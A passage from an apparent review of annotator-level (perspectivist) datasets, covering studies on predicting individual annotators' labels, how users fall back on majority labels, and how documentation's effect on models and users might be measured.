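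The gains depend on having earlier labels from the same people, because Deng and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same annotators. The method also wouldn't work with majority labels alone. The invented dataset has 125 labels per annotator, close to the average of 133 in TID-8's humour dataset, so other researchers could try the method if the curators publish all 25,000 labels with stable identifiers.

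Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, reused individual labels on a larger scale. They gathered 46 English datasets and trained 15 algorithms to predict how particular annotators would label texts. They then examined whose labels the algorithms predicted well, using a measure of how far each annotator differed from the others:

disagreement on a text = other annotators who gave a different label / other annotators who labelled the text

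Two of the five annotators called the "enriched" post harmful. Each disagreed with three of the other four annotators, so each scores 0.75 on this post. The three who called it not harmful each disagreed with two of the other four, so each scores 0.50. An annotator's overall score is the average across all the texts they labelled.

The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement added about 0.025 to an annotator's squared error, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1. The pattern held no matter which family of algorithms the researchers excluded. They had also expected better predictions for annotators who had contributed more labels, but found no significant effect.

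Models are worst at reproducing the unusual readings that annotator-level releases are meant to preserve, which is awkward for perspectivists. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the original datasets' creators to remove invalid labels.

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This advice is reasonable for prescriptive datasets, but in a descriptive dataset, stricter guidelines might improve the models' scores by removing the differences the dataset was supposed to record.

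Both studies rely mainly on identifiers and past labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues avoided demographic information because they were concerned about using it to predict people's behaviour. Their work gives good reason to publish a well-organised label file, but it provides no evidence that a positionality statement or a description of the annotators improves a model.

### How often users fall back on the majority label

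No one seems to have published a count of how often later users of annotator-level datasets ignore the individual labels. Collections such as TID-8 show that some researchers use these labels, but the collections don't cover people who download the same datasets and train on the majority label. That practice is probably common, since Deng and colleagues describe combining labels into a single answer as the conventional approach.

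Using individual labels also takes more work. Lowmanstone and colleagues had to convert every release into a common format and merge duplicate texts before they could start. If the invented dataset's post file has a column called "label", a busy engineer will probably train on it and never open the label file. If the column were called "majority_vote", the engineer would at least know that somebody had chosen to combine the labels that way. The curators could go further by making individual labels the default download and offering the majority labels separately.

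Researchers could measure fallback by finding all the papers that use a particular annotator-level dataset and recording whether each used individual labels, vote shares or the majority label for training or testing. Counting downloads of the two files separately would be quicker but less accurate, because people often download files they don't use.

### Whether models improve and people benefit

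None of the studies of datasheets or personal disclosure measured a model that someone had built after reading the documentation. *Biased programmers or biased data* describes a field experiment with a suitable method. AI practitioners built models to predict people's mathematical literacy, some using a representative training sample and others using a skewed one that fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. The researchers could then compare the models' predictions without relying on what the practitioners said about bias.

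A trial of documentation could give every engineer the same skewed dataset and give half of them a document explaining how it became skewed. With the invented dataset, researchers could then run the finished filters on new posts that recent immigrants had judged. If the filters built by engineers who had read about the bank account rule missed fewer threats than the other engineers' filters, the documentation would have changed the models.

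Even that would leave the effect on the forum's users unknown, and no study described here has followed the people a better-documented model was used on. AXLE changed the labels that annotators gave, and annotator embeddings can help a model predict who will object to a post, but neither determines how a company will act. If a filter correctly predicts that most immigrants will call a post harmful and most other people won't, the forum company still has to choose a rule for whether to remove it. The company could find out whether the rule helped by comparing how many threats its users report, and how many removals they appeal, before and after the change.
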